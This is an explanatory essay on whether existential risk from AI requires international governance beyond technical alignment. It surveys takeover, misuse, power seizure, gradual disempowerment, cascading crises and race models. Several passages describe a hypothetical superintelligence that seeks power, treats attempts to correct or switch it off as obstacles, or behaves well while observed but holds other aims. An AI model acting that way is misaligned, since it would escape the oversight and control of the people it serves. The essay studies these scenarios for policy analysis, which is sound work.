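# Does existential risk from AI call for international governance as well as technical alignment?

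## What the question asks

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically damages humanity's prospects. In May 2023, hundreds of AI experts, including leaders of several major AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not propose a way to reduce the risk. Many researchers look for one in technical alignment, which means methods that make AI systems do what people intend. Others think that states must also agree on what anyone may build, and under what conditions.

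As of December 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applied the stricter test of reliable completion and found that agents could complete coding tasks of only about half an hour. No released model is a superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

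### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the standard definition of existential risk in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). Such a risk threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. The word "premature" matters because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually, at the latest in the heat death of the universe. Bostrom lists extinction as one of four classes of existential risk. In the other three, humanity stagnates permanently, for instance after a collapse from which it never recovers; reaches the height of its technology in a badly and irreversibly flawed form; or reaches a good position and later ruins it. Gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, could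 therefore count as existential without a sudden takeover.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that need not be permanent, and authors set the threshold in different places. The gap between catastrophic and existential harm is larger than the terms suggest. Bostrom notes that the world wars and the Spanish flu hardly show on a graph of world population over the past century. He also quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he saw it between the two wars, because only extinction would prevent all later human history. Whether or not one accepts that valuation, the distinction affects what evidence can show. An incident that kills people or loses money is fairly direct evidence about catastrophic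 risk, but only indirect evidence about existential risk from new technology, for which humanity has no track record.

Technical alignment is the training, testing and monitoring meant to make an AI system act as its developers or users intend. In one common training method, people rate a model's outputs and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people rate highly. A system is misaligned when its behaviour or aims differ from what its developers or users intended, whether or not harm follows.

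The last clause of that definition matters, as an example from the computer scientist Gerrit Großmann shows. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), he imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system was aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later did severe harm, a test based on consequences would relabel the same act as misaligned decades afterwards. Großmann wants the intention fixed in advance, since otherwise "misalignment" can explain any failure in hindsight. Another reason to keep the term narrow is that if "aligned" meant that everything turned out well for humanity, aligned AI could not cause a catastrophe by definition, and there would be nothing left to investigate. Some authors do use the term more broadly. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*,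 distinguishes technical alignment with an operator's intentions from "sociotechnical alignment" with collective welfare, which includes organisations, laws and incentives.

A socio-technical system consists of AI systems and the people, firms, states, rules and incentives that shape their use. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply research on industrial disasters to AI. They count review procedures, purchasing practices and commercial pressure as parts of an AI system, along with its data and models. A central lesson they take from that research is that accidents can happen when no component has failed.

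Traffic jams are an everyday case. Physicists in Japan put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round, with no bottleneck, and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 kilometres an hour. Traffic flowed freely at first, but small changes in speed made the drivers behind brake gently, and the braking built up as it travelled backwards until cars briefly stopped. The cause lay in how many cars shared the track and how each driver reacted to the one in front, so inspecting all 22 cars would not have revealed it. Navigation apps can make traffic worse even while giving each user the route they want. In 2017 they diverted so many drivers from crowded highways through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways.

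Changing how the whole system works can ease congestion that better cars would not cure. In an experiment in ten large US cities, Google Research found that coordinating a small fraction of trips improved driving speeds citywide. One company did this without a treaty, so a harm that arises from a whole system does not automatically call for international action.

International governance means the agreements, standards and institutions through which states jointly guide or restrict the development and use of AI. It differs from a company's safety policy and from a single country's laws, although states usually implement their agreements through national law.

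### Two routes to the same conclusion

People who support international governance of AI hold different views of alignment. The alignment-first view is that alignment would solve the problem, but nobody has achieved it yet, so states must hold AI back until somebody does. The socio-technical view is that catastrophe remains possible even if every AI system is aligned.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that was among the first to work on alignment, takes the alignment-first route. MIRI's *The Problem* starts from the expectation that AI will surpass human ability. Systems that can complete long and difficult projects must keep pursuing an objective when obstacles appear, and MIRI expects superintelligence to do this very well. Developers cannot reliably choose that objective with current methods. They adjust a neural network until its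 behaviour looks right rather than writing aims into it, and a network with other aims could also behave well while observed. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would treat human attempts to correct it or switch it off as obstacles, and it would have other uses for the resources that people need to live. Engineers normally learn from failures, but people might not survive the first serious failure here. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at over 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

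MIRI therefore concludes that AI development should stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". It thinks the halt has to be international because a cautious developer can't stop an incautious one by halting its own work, and because oversight by the United States and a few close allies would leave everyone else free to continue. MIRI wants states to coordinate a global moratorium on superintelligence and enforce it collectively. The moratorium would be temporary in principle, though MIRI thinks the research could easily take several generations of scientists.

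Großmann gives one of the most direct statements of the premise behind the socio-technical route. He doubts that alignment can be solved at all. He argues that there is no single fixed target, because people disagree about values and change their minds, partly under the influence of AI. Even with a fixed target, worst-case results in computer science rule out a general procedure that could certify every sufficiently complex system in all the conditions it might meet, though he accepts that narrow, well-specified problems can be solvable. Most important here, even if a system satisfies an agreed target, its alignment need not carry over to a group of such systems or to the society around them.

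One of his examples is software that predicts where crime will occur. Police go where the software predicts crime and observe more of it there. Those observations enter the next prediction, which sends more police to the same area. This loop can keep escalating even if officers record crime accurately wherever they are. Another example is a small hacking group facing an unfamiliar target. An aligned model explains the software, interprets some logs and adapts some code. Each piece of help is permissible, but together they may make an attack feasible when the group would otherwise have abandoned it.

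*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) uses guns to distinguish security from safety. A gun is secure if only its owner can take it from a safe, while a society is safe if people do not shoot each other. That safety depends on laws, liability, training and norms, and no improvement to the gun's mechanism would produce it.

This is far from showing an existential risk, and further still from showing the need for a treaty. Großmann considers the objection that alignment is supposed to prevent catastrophes, not every bad effect. He replies that nobody can reliably pick out the catastrophic effects in advance, because small changes in a complex society can interact and cross thresholds. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that any particular chain of events ends in extinction or permanent loss. He wants technical alignment to complement political and institutional measures, such as monitoring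 effects after deployment, holding deployers accountable and making institutions more resilient, but he does not ask for an international halt. Kroll and colleagues share much of the premise but reject the existential framing outright. They regard talk of risk "from AI", especially from hypothetical future systems, as a distraction from the organisations and incentives that produce accidents now.

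The routes also conflict. If Großmann is right that alignment has no general solution, a halt that lasts until alignment is solved has no natural end. He also worries that waiting for such a solution will delay measures that societies already need.

### Four claims

The case for international governance can be divided into four claims, each of which calls for its own evidence.

1. Serious risks remain even if technical alignment succeeds.
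2. The measures that companies and national governments now have in place leave serious risks open.
3. No company or state can close those risks alone.
4. International action is feasible and better than the alternatives.

The socio-technical route requires all four claims. It also requires the remaining risks to be existential in scale, because lesser risks might justify a treaty without answering a question about existential risk. The alignment-first route replaces the claim that risks remain beyond alignment with the premise that developers will not solve alignment before they build superintelligence. It still depends on the other three claims, with misaligned superintelligence as the risk in question. A real breakthrough in alignment would therefore remove most of MIRI's case and leave the socio-technical one intact. Proof that aligned systems do harm in groups would add little to MIRI's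 case.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Alignment work bears most directly on malfunctions, including loss of control. A system that reliably does what its user wants can also help a malicious user. Developers can train it to refuse, but Großmann reports from game theory that if a model cannot tell benign users from malicious ones, advice that fully helps the benign users also helps the malicious ones. Systemic risks come from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, so they can grow even when each system works as intended.

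Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements. Whether a measure is voluntary or legally required does not determine whether it works, so the claim about present measures depends on what companies and governments have actually done under them.

The claim that nobody can eliminate the risks alone depends largely on race dynamics, the pressure on rival companies or states to cut safety to keep up. The claim would be weaker if one country controlled something every developer needs, or if caution put developers at little disadvantage.

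The last claim compares international action with the alternatives, and it is easy to argue only half of it. Evidence that AI poses a grave danger is not enough to establish the claim. International action might be feasible but worse than stronger national law or investment in resilience. It might also be the best option in theory but unachievable, or create new dangers by concentrating power.

### Five degrees of international action

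"International action" covers arrangements that have little in common beyond the participation of states. They run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Degree | What states do | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Pool research findings and assessments of risk | Time, and some confidentiality |
| Common standards | Agree how developers should test, secure and report on AI systems | Some freedom to write their own rules |
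| Red lines | Prohibit an AI capability, behaviour or use outright | The option they have prohibited |
| Verified limits on development | Cap or halt certain work and let other parties check compliance | Secrecy about chips, data centres and research |
| A joint institution with powers of its own | Create a body that can inspect, decide or penalise without asking every member each time | Part of their authority over AI |

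States and scientists already share information. More than 100 experts contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. By design, the report makes no policy recommendations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers research priorities for assessing risk and building reliable systems.

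Common standards are harder, partly because governments do not share a vocabulary. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" for harm that arises as AI changes society, but in the European Union's AI Act it means risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Governments also start from different principles. Wa Nkongolo describes the European approach as rights-based, the American as market-led and the Chinese as state-centred.

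MIRI wants red lines at a minimum, including a worldwide ban on superintelligence. It also wants governments to prepare an "off switch" to enforce the ban, under which states would track the relevant hardware and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. MIRI's governance team drafted an international agreement along these lines in 2025. The socio-technical route does not specify in advance how much governance is needed, because the remedy depends on which risk remains.

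Evidence for one degree need not support the next. Scientists from rival states can write a report together, but that is little evidence that those states would admit inspectors to their data centres. A good argument for inspections does not by itself justify a body that can order a shutdown. A stronger degree also does not always solve the problems that a weaker one would. A cap on the computing power used to train new models might delay superintelligence, but it would not stop existing agents from flooding a public office with applications. Großmann suggests that developers and the affected institutions coordinate directly to address that problem.

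## Proposed paths from AI to catastrophe

Researchers have proposed five main paths from AI to an existential catastrophe: a sudden takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, a small group using obedient AI to seize power, gradual disempowerment, and a build-up of crises that leaves society too weak to survive a shock. Technical alignment would stop some of these paths early but not others. None of the five has happened, so the evidence consists of arguments, thought experiments and historical comparisons.

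### Takeover by misaligned AI

MIRI fears that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would take power and resources from people, who would then die or permanently lose control of their future. Alignment would prevent the takeover, because a system with the intended goals would have no reason to push aside the people who set them.

Many of the proposed paths depend on the claim that power helps with almost any goal, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might stop people from switching it off, since that would end production, and turn the resources they live on into paperclips. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a feedback loop in which more computing power would make such a system more capable, and greater capability would help it acquire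 more computing power, and later factories and power grids. In this scenario, nothing would limit the AI's growth the way a shortage of prey limits the number of predators.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend the claim that an AI could have reason to seek extreme power against two objections from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin. He argues that extreme power need not serve a goal better than a moderate amount, and that trying to subdue humanity has drawbacks, so an AI might do better to concentrate on its task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for an AI far superior to people, and that many goals, such as "maximise pleasure", have no natural stopping point, unlike "have fun tonight". An AI that can do many things at once could also seek power while working directly on its task.

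The other objection is that AI may not pursue any goal consistently, because training might leave it with a set of habits that different situations trigger. They answer that AI this capable should be able to plan, and that a planner would recognise that power is useful. They call the argument credible but think that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

Catastrophe is not certain even if alignment fails. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive, and alignment is only one of them. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming powerful enough to be a threat, humanity might ban the research, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. They see a difficulty with each. Detection, for example, would have to become ever more reliable as the systems became more powerful. Their standard for survival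 is also fairly low, since it includes a world where AI holds political control but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent loss of political control could count as an existential catastrophe.

The takeover could come from more than one system. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested in *What failure looks like* (2019) that training could produce patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, as competition does in economies and ecosystems. Such patterns could come to dominate a system and cause a sudden breakdown. Better alignment would also help in this case, because nobody would have intended those patterns.

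### Misuse and the seizure of power

In deliberate misuse, people use a working AI system to cause harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides the case of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons into a hazard (a model with knowledge useful for making such a weapon), an event (the weapon's release) and a consequence (mass injury and death). Chin's threshold for a catastrophic risk is harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, which falls well short of extinction. The same knowledge can serve medical research, so leaving it out of a model would make the model less useful for that research.

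Alignment can break this chain only if the system puts its developer's wish to refuse dangerous requests above what the attacker wants. Refusals offer less protection when the person with bad intentions is the developer, or can give the developer orders. In the seizure chain, a company, government or faction gains sole or nearly sole control of very powerful AI that does what the group wants. The group uses it to take control covertly, or to manipulate populations into accepting its leadership, and nobody else is strong enough to remove the group. Aligning the AI with the group's intentions does not break this chain. The plan requires that alignment, because nobody can carry out a plan with AI that reliably pursues something else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human can be trusted with so much power. Wider access would not necessarily help, since anyone with such AI could try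 to subjugate the others, although rivals with comparable systems might be able to resist.

Preventing misalignment can conflict with preventing misuse. A superintelligence might take over if it is misaligned, or give its operators the means to take over if it is aligned. A technique that makes a system follow instructions more reliably reduces the chance that it pursues goals of its own, but also lets a malicious operator do more with it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

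They describe this as a trade-off that varies with the technique and the setting, and they think some forms of alignment could avoid it. For example, a system whose own goal was to protect people from harm should refuse to help a tyrant. But its developers would have to choose that goal over obedience to themselves, and a would-be tyrant among them would have strong reason not to. As AI obeys more reliably, it also matters more who gives the orders and who can overrule them. Besides better techniques, including methods for controlling AI that may be misaligned, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung particularly emphasize good governance.

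### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment requires neither an attacker nor an AI that rebels. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observes that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A less visible reason is that these systems cannot run without people. An economy needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to meet at least some human needs. AI that replaces people would weaken their deliberate control and remove much of that dependence.

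In this scenario, AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most tasks, and organisations that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't. As the economy, culture and the state come to depend less on people, their output drifts away from what people want, until people no longer have the means to correct this. Alignment does not reliably stop any of these steps, because each AI system can do what its owner asks while society as a whole moves in a direction that few people would choose.

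Kulveit and colleagues built on earlier warnings. In the slower half of his 2019 account, Christiano warned that machine learning would make society much better at getting "what we can measure", at the expense of what people care about. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes scenarios in which humanity dies out without any single person or AI system being the cause. His "robust agent-agnostic processes" continue no matter who carries out their parts, as wars and economies do. In a later version, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined companies that automate to work faster and prefer to trade with other automated companies. Eventually the companies in this "production web" no longer need people as workers or customers, and have no commercial reason to protect them.

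In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. Most of the economy therefore consists of people producing things for other people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for the complex tasks as well. Households would then lose wages, and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces. In a mild version, people would remain rich while their share of economic decisions shrank. In a severe one, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities even as the economy boomed.

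The argument about culture is similar but more speculative. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, and communities badly damaged by them tended to lose out to others. If AI systems write, select and pass on most ideas, that limit on the spread of harmful ideologies weakens. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now make even other companies' models behave similarly. The harm was slight, but the persona spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

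People often rely on one of these systems to restrain another, as when a state regulates a market. Kulveit and colleagues point out that influence can also run the other way. For decades the tobacco industry used its profits to shape government policy and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem from one system to another. If a state regulates AI-generated media to protect its citizens, it gains power over how they see the world at a time when it needs them less.

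### One chain in full

In a hypothetical rich democracy, wages make up 60% of national income and every AI system does exactly what its user asks. An insurance company replaces its claims staff with AI agents, its costs fall, and its competitors do the same. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise early in automation, which may make it look harmless or even good for workers, but they collapse before automation is complete.

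As automation spreads, strikes become less effective because employers depend less on the work that unions can withhold. Boycotts also weaken because households account for a smaller share of spending.

Suppose wages fall to 10% of national income. The government replaces the lost income tax with a tax on AI profits and pays every citizen a generous allowance. Most people live comfortably, and the government may have more money than before. But citizens now rely on payments from a government that no longer depends on their earnings. Political scientists have described a similar pattern in states funded by oil revenue, whose rulers need less cooperation from the population and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

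In one proposed path, elections continue, but ministers ask AI systems what to propose, how to draft it and what the existing law means, and few people can check the answers. The companies that own the AI spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying. The police and the army automate. Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd might always have refused, so even a dictator had to keep the security forces reasonably content. Obedient machines remove that risk, and AI surveillance could find the organisers before a crowd gathers. A later government could postpone an election without facing a tax revolt, an effective general strike or a mutiny.

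Alignment would have prevented the AI systems from deceiving their users or seizing power for themselves, but it would not have given workers, taxpayers or soldiers their leverage back. Automated forces designed to refuse unlawful orders could have made a difference near the end. A government that wanted obedience would not have bought such machines voluntarily, so a law or constitution adopted while citizens still had leverage would have had to require them.

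The argument is weakest on voting. None of its steps would force a government to abandon elections, and comfortable voters could still insist on human control. Norway, for example, remained a democracy after it found oil. The argument does show that governments would have less to lose by ignoring the public, which makes disempowerment easier but not inevitable.

Wide ownership of AI companies would help if most people held substantial shares and kept them, because systems that truly serve their shareholders should not work against them. But an initial advantage may not last. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

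### Crises that accumulate

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two paths to existential catastrophe. A "decisive" one is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as the paperclip takeover. In an "accumulative" one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this with climate change, where each emission seems minor but the combined effect can be irreversible. The accumulative path ends with systems breaking down, whereas in the worked example of gradual disempowerment above, they run smoothly.

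Her "perfect storm MISTER" scenario is named after the harms involved: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It is set in 2040, when deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and assemble them into networks that can attack infrastructure. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth. The United States and China lead separate economic blocs with incompatible technology. These figures describe an imagined world and are not forecasts.

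An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. After years of disinformation, many people no longer believe their governments, which makes it hard to restore order. AI errors that were tolerable in calm conditions now disrupt hospitals and communications. Each government is too busy with its own emergency to help the others. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may not recover.

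Alignment could remove some of the strands, such as the errors in hospital systems and any attack that an AI system launched against its operators' wishes. But aligned AI would still help propagandists manipulate people, governments monitor the public, and employers cut costs, because that is what they intend to do.

The main weakness is the last step, the claim that collapse would be irreversible, because civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but it did not cause an irreversible collapse, so it is little evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh accepts that the monitoring systems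 would need a lot of development, and wants researchers to test and refine the hypothesis with simulations.

### From catastrophe to extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses failure-mode analysis to look for gaps in these chains. It distinguishes three permanent outcomes: the death of all humans, the collapse of civilisation, and the loss of human influence over the future. It then lists the steps that a path through catastrophe to one of these outcomes has to explain, each of which needs its own evidence. A dangerous use or failure of AI must have serious effects in the real world. Those effects must spread widely, attempts to stop them must fail, and the result must be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Finally, any survivors must be unable to preserve or rebuild what matters.

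The earlier steps are easier to study. Research on accidents and connected networks shows how failures can spread from one system to another. The last step, from global disaster to extinction, is the most speculative, because people live in many places, depend on infrastructure to different degrees and can adapt. Even a disaster that killed billions would leave survivors, and anyone arguing that extinction would follow has to explain what happens to them. If the survivors failed to recover for a long time, that would not prove that recovery was impossible.

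Their accounting for the total risk is simple:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes if a catastrophe happens. With invented numbers, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a Q of 90% would add one percentage point to the total. The final term covers losses that involve no such catastrophe, including gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki estimate none of these quantities, but the formula shows why someone can expect AI disasters and still think extinction very unlikely.

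Some of the five paths meet this test better than others. A takeover offers at least a possible explanation for the last step, because a hostile or indifferent superintelligence could go on taking what survivors need. A released pathogen would have to reach isolated populations or leave too few people to continue, and an accumulation of crises would have to prevent recovery everywhere. Seizure of power and gradual disempowerment need no deaths, but the loss must be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that handing decisions to AI is not enough to show that the loss is permanent. People would also have to lose every realistic way of taking the decisions back.

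Some researchers think disempowerment would lead to extinction. Critch suggests that automated industries could become able to sustain an economy without people, and that pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict would then kill everyone. In 2024 he put the chance of extinction by this general route at 50%, though this is his own judgement and not the output of a tested model.

### Would people notice and stop it?

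People who lose their jobs, income and influence usually object. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) centres his critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues on this point. He argues that they describe only feedback loops that make matters worse, and that they treat the public as passive. History suggests that people do resist. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already used a strike to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were.

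Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union has stronger traditions of market regulation and social security than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over its economy. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely. He expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they believe is coming.

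This is a strong criticism of any account in which disempowerment proceeds smoothly, but it gives weaker grounds for expecting that people would win. Jedlička himself says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The Luddites also lived in an economy that still needed workers, which gave later generations bargaining power. In the worked example, each stage of automation makes resistance less effective, and the early rise in wages gives people less reason to resist while they could still succeed.

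Kulveit and colleagues give a different reason why noticing might not be enough. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the profits to influence the politicians and media through which the public would respond. Christiano gave another reason in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Once AI systems are collectively much more powerful than humans, he said, people may eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would oppose doing so, and by then most of these actors would be machines. His argument applies best to AI with aims of its own. Obedient AI would accept a reversal if its users ordered one, so the opposition would have to come from owners and governments that benefit from the new arrangement.

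Dependence on an AI system could make it hard to switch off even without opposition. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep the legal right and physical ability to switch a system off but have no workable way to run essential services without it. The remedies they name include independent backup systems, staff who keep their expertise, and rehearsed procedures for changing over.

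The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more trust in institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its main effects to take decades because organisations and laws change slowly. That would give companies and regulators time to keep people in control through audits, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can access. They recommend making societies more resilient, so that they can withstand and recover from harm, rather than restricting who may have advanced AI. For example, they would strengthen computer defences against AI-assisted hacking. They warn that restricting access would concentrate AI in a few hands and create single points of failure.

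The rapid progress of AI in mathematics and software does not refute this view, because its forecast is about adoption rather than ability. Past experience also gives the view some support, since aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all developed institutions that manage serious hazards, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge. They reply that institutions can improve and still fall behind, especially when incentives favour quick deployment. Kulveit and colleagues would add that companies with strict human oversight may lose to competitors without it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether competition will weaken human control faster than institutions can strengthen it.

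Resilience suits some paths better than others. It directly addresses accumulating crises, since backup power and trusted sources of information would help in almost any emergency. It would also limit the damage from many kinds of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentration applies to the seizure of power as well. Resilience is a poor answer to a superintelligence that people cannot stop after it acts, so its defenders have to show that institutions would never let an AI system reach that position.

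### Which paths one state could block

All five paths can cross borders, but states have more power over some of them than others.

| Path | What one state could do alone | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Stop or supervise development on its territory | Misaligned systems that others build |
| Deliberate misuse | Restrict dangerous models and materials, and prepare its health system | Attackers abroad, and diseases that spread |
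| Seizure of power | Divide control over AI and limit automated security forces | A foreign group with overwhelming power |
| Gradual disempowerment | Keep people in important decisions and tax AI income | Competition from more automated economies and armies |
| Accumulating crises | Strengthen its power grids, markets and public information | Shocks that arrive through trade, finance and networks |

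An AI takeover is the hardest path for a state to block alone, because a single superintelligence built anywhere could threaten everyone. Cappelen and colleagues argue that a lasting ban would need every country's agreement, although each has an interest in the benefits of advanced AI. If only one or two states could build such systems, fewer would need to agree at first. A domestic seizure of power is the easiest to block alone, because a state can strengthen its own courts, legislature and divided command over the armed forces without other states' agreement.

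Gradual disempowerment falls in between. A country could protect its citizens' role by law, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it might give up economic growth to do so. The most powerful economies could then be those whose people had the least influence, and other countries would come under pressure to follow. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such protections depend on international coordination. Jedlička's point about diverging countries weakens this conclusion somewhat, because if states can remain different for a long time, some could preserve human control and show others how to do it.

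For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risks, she favours a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators do. A central international institution strong enough to control all advanced AI might prevent a machine takeover, but anyone who captured the institution would hold the kind of power that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think nobody should be trusted with.

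## Models of racing between companies and states

How much a state or company can achieve by being careful depends partly on what its rivals do in response. Researchers study this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They state what each side wants and believes, then look for stable combinations of choices, called Nash equilibria, in which no side could do better by changing only its own choice.

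### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a model that later work on AI races still draws on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

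A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1. µ reflects how much skill matters compared with taking risks, so a team gains little by cutting precautions when µ is large.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. Suppose all n teams choose the same s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

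se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance is 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], as long as µ is less than en − e + 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead of the second. With a gap of Δ between them, its safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] when µ is less than e, and other formulas cover larger values of µ. Setting µ to 1 gives these chances of disaster:

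| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more enmity between teams always raises the danger, and more teams usually do. Adding teams can lower the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information about capabilities also raises the danger, since a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks. They suggest building trust between teams or merging them.

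Every team in this model could build AI with complete safety, but some choose not to because it would slow them down. Disaster can therefore happen even when the technical problem has a solution. Alignment research still helps if it lets teams be safe with less delay, and a method that caused no delay would remove the danger. However, the model leaves out two options that matter for governance. Teams cannot decide against building AI, and they cannot watch their rivals and respond, because each team chooses its safety level only once.

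### A worked example

Each of two states can either race to develop AI or hold back and develop it carefully. The numbers in this example are invented. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, a rival's safe win 0.5 and a disaster 0. If both hold back, there is no disaster and each is equally likely to win, so each can expect 0.75. If both race, there is a 40% chance of disaster, which reduces the expected value to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. A state that races alone always wins, but it may cause a disaster.

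| What a state does | Its payoff if a lone racer has a 30% risk of disaster | Its payoff if a lone racer has a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back, as its rival does | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Races alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Holds back while its rival races | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Races, as its rival does | 0.45 | 0.45 |

At 30%, a state should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back (0.75 versus 0.70) and race if it expects its rival to race (0.45 versus 0.35). This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, but both states prefer mutual restraint.

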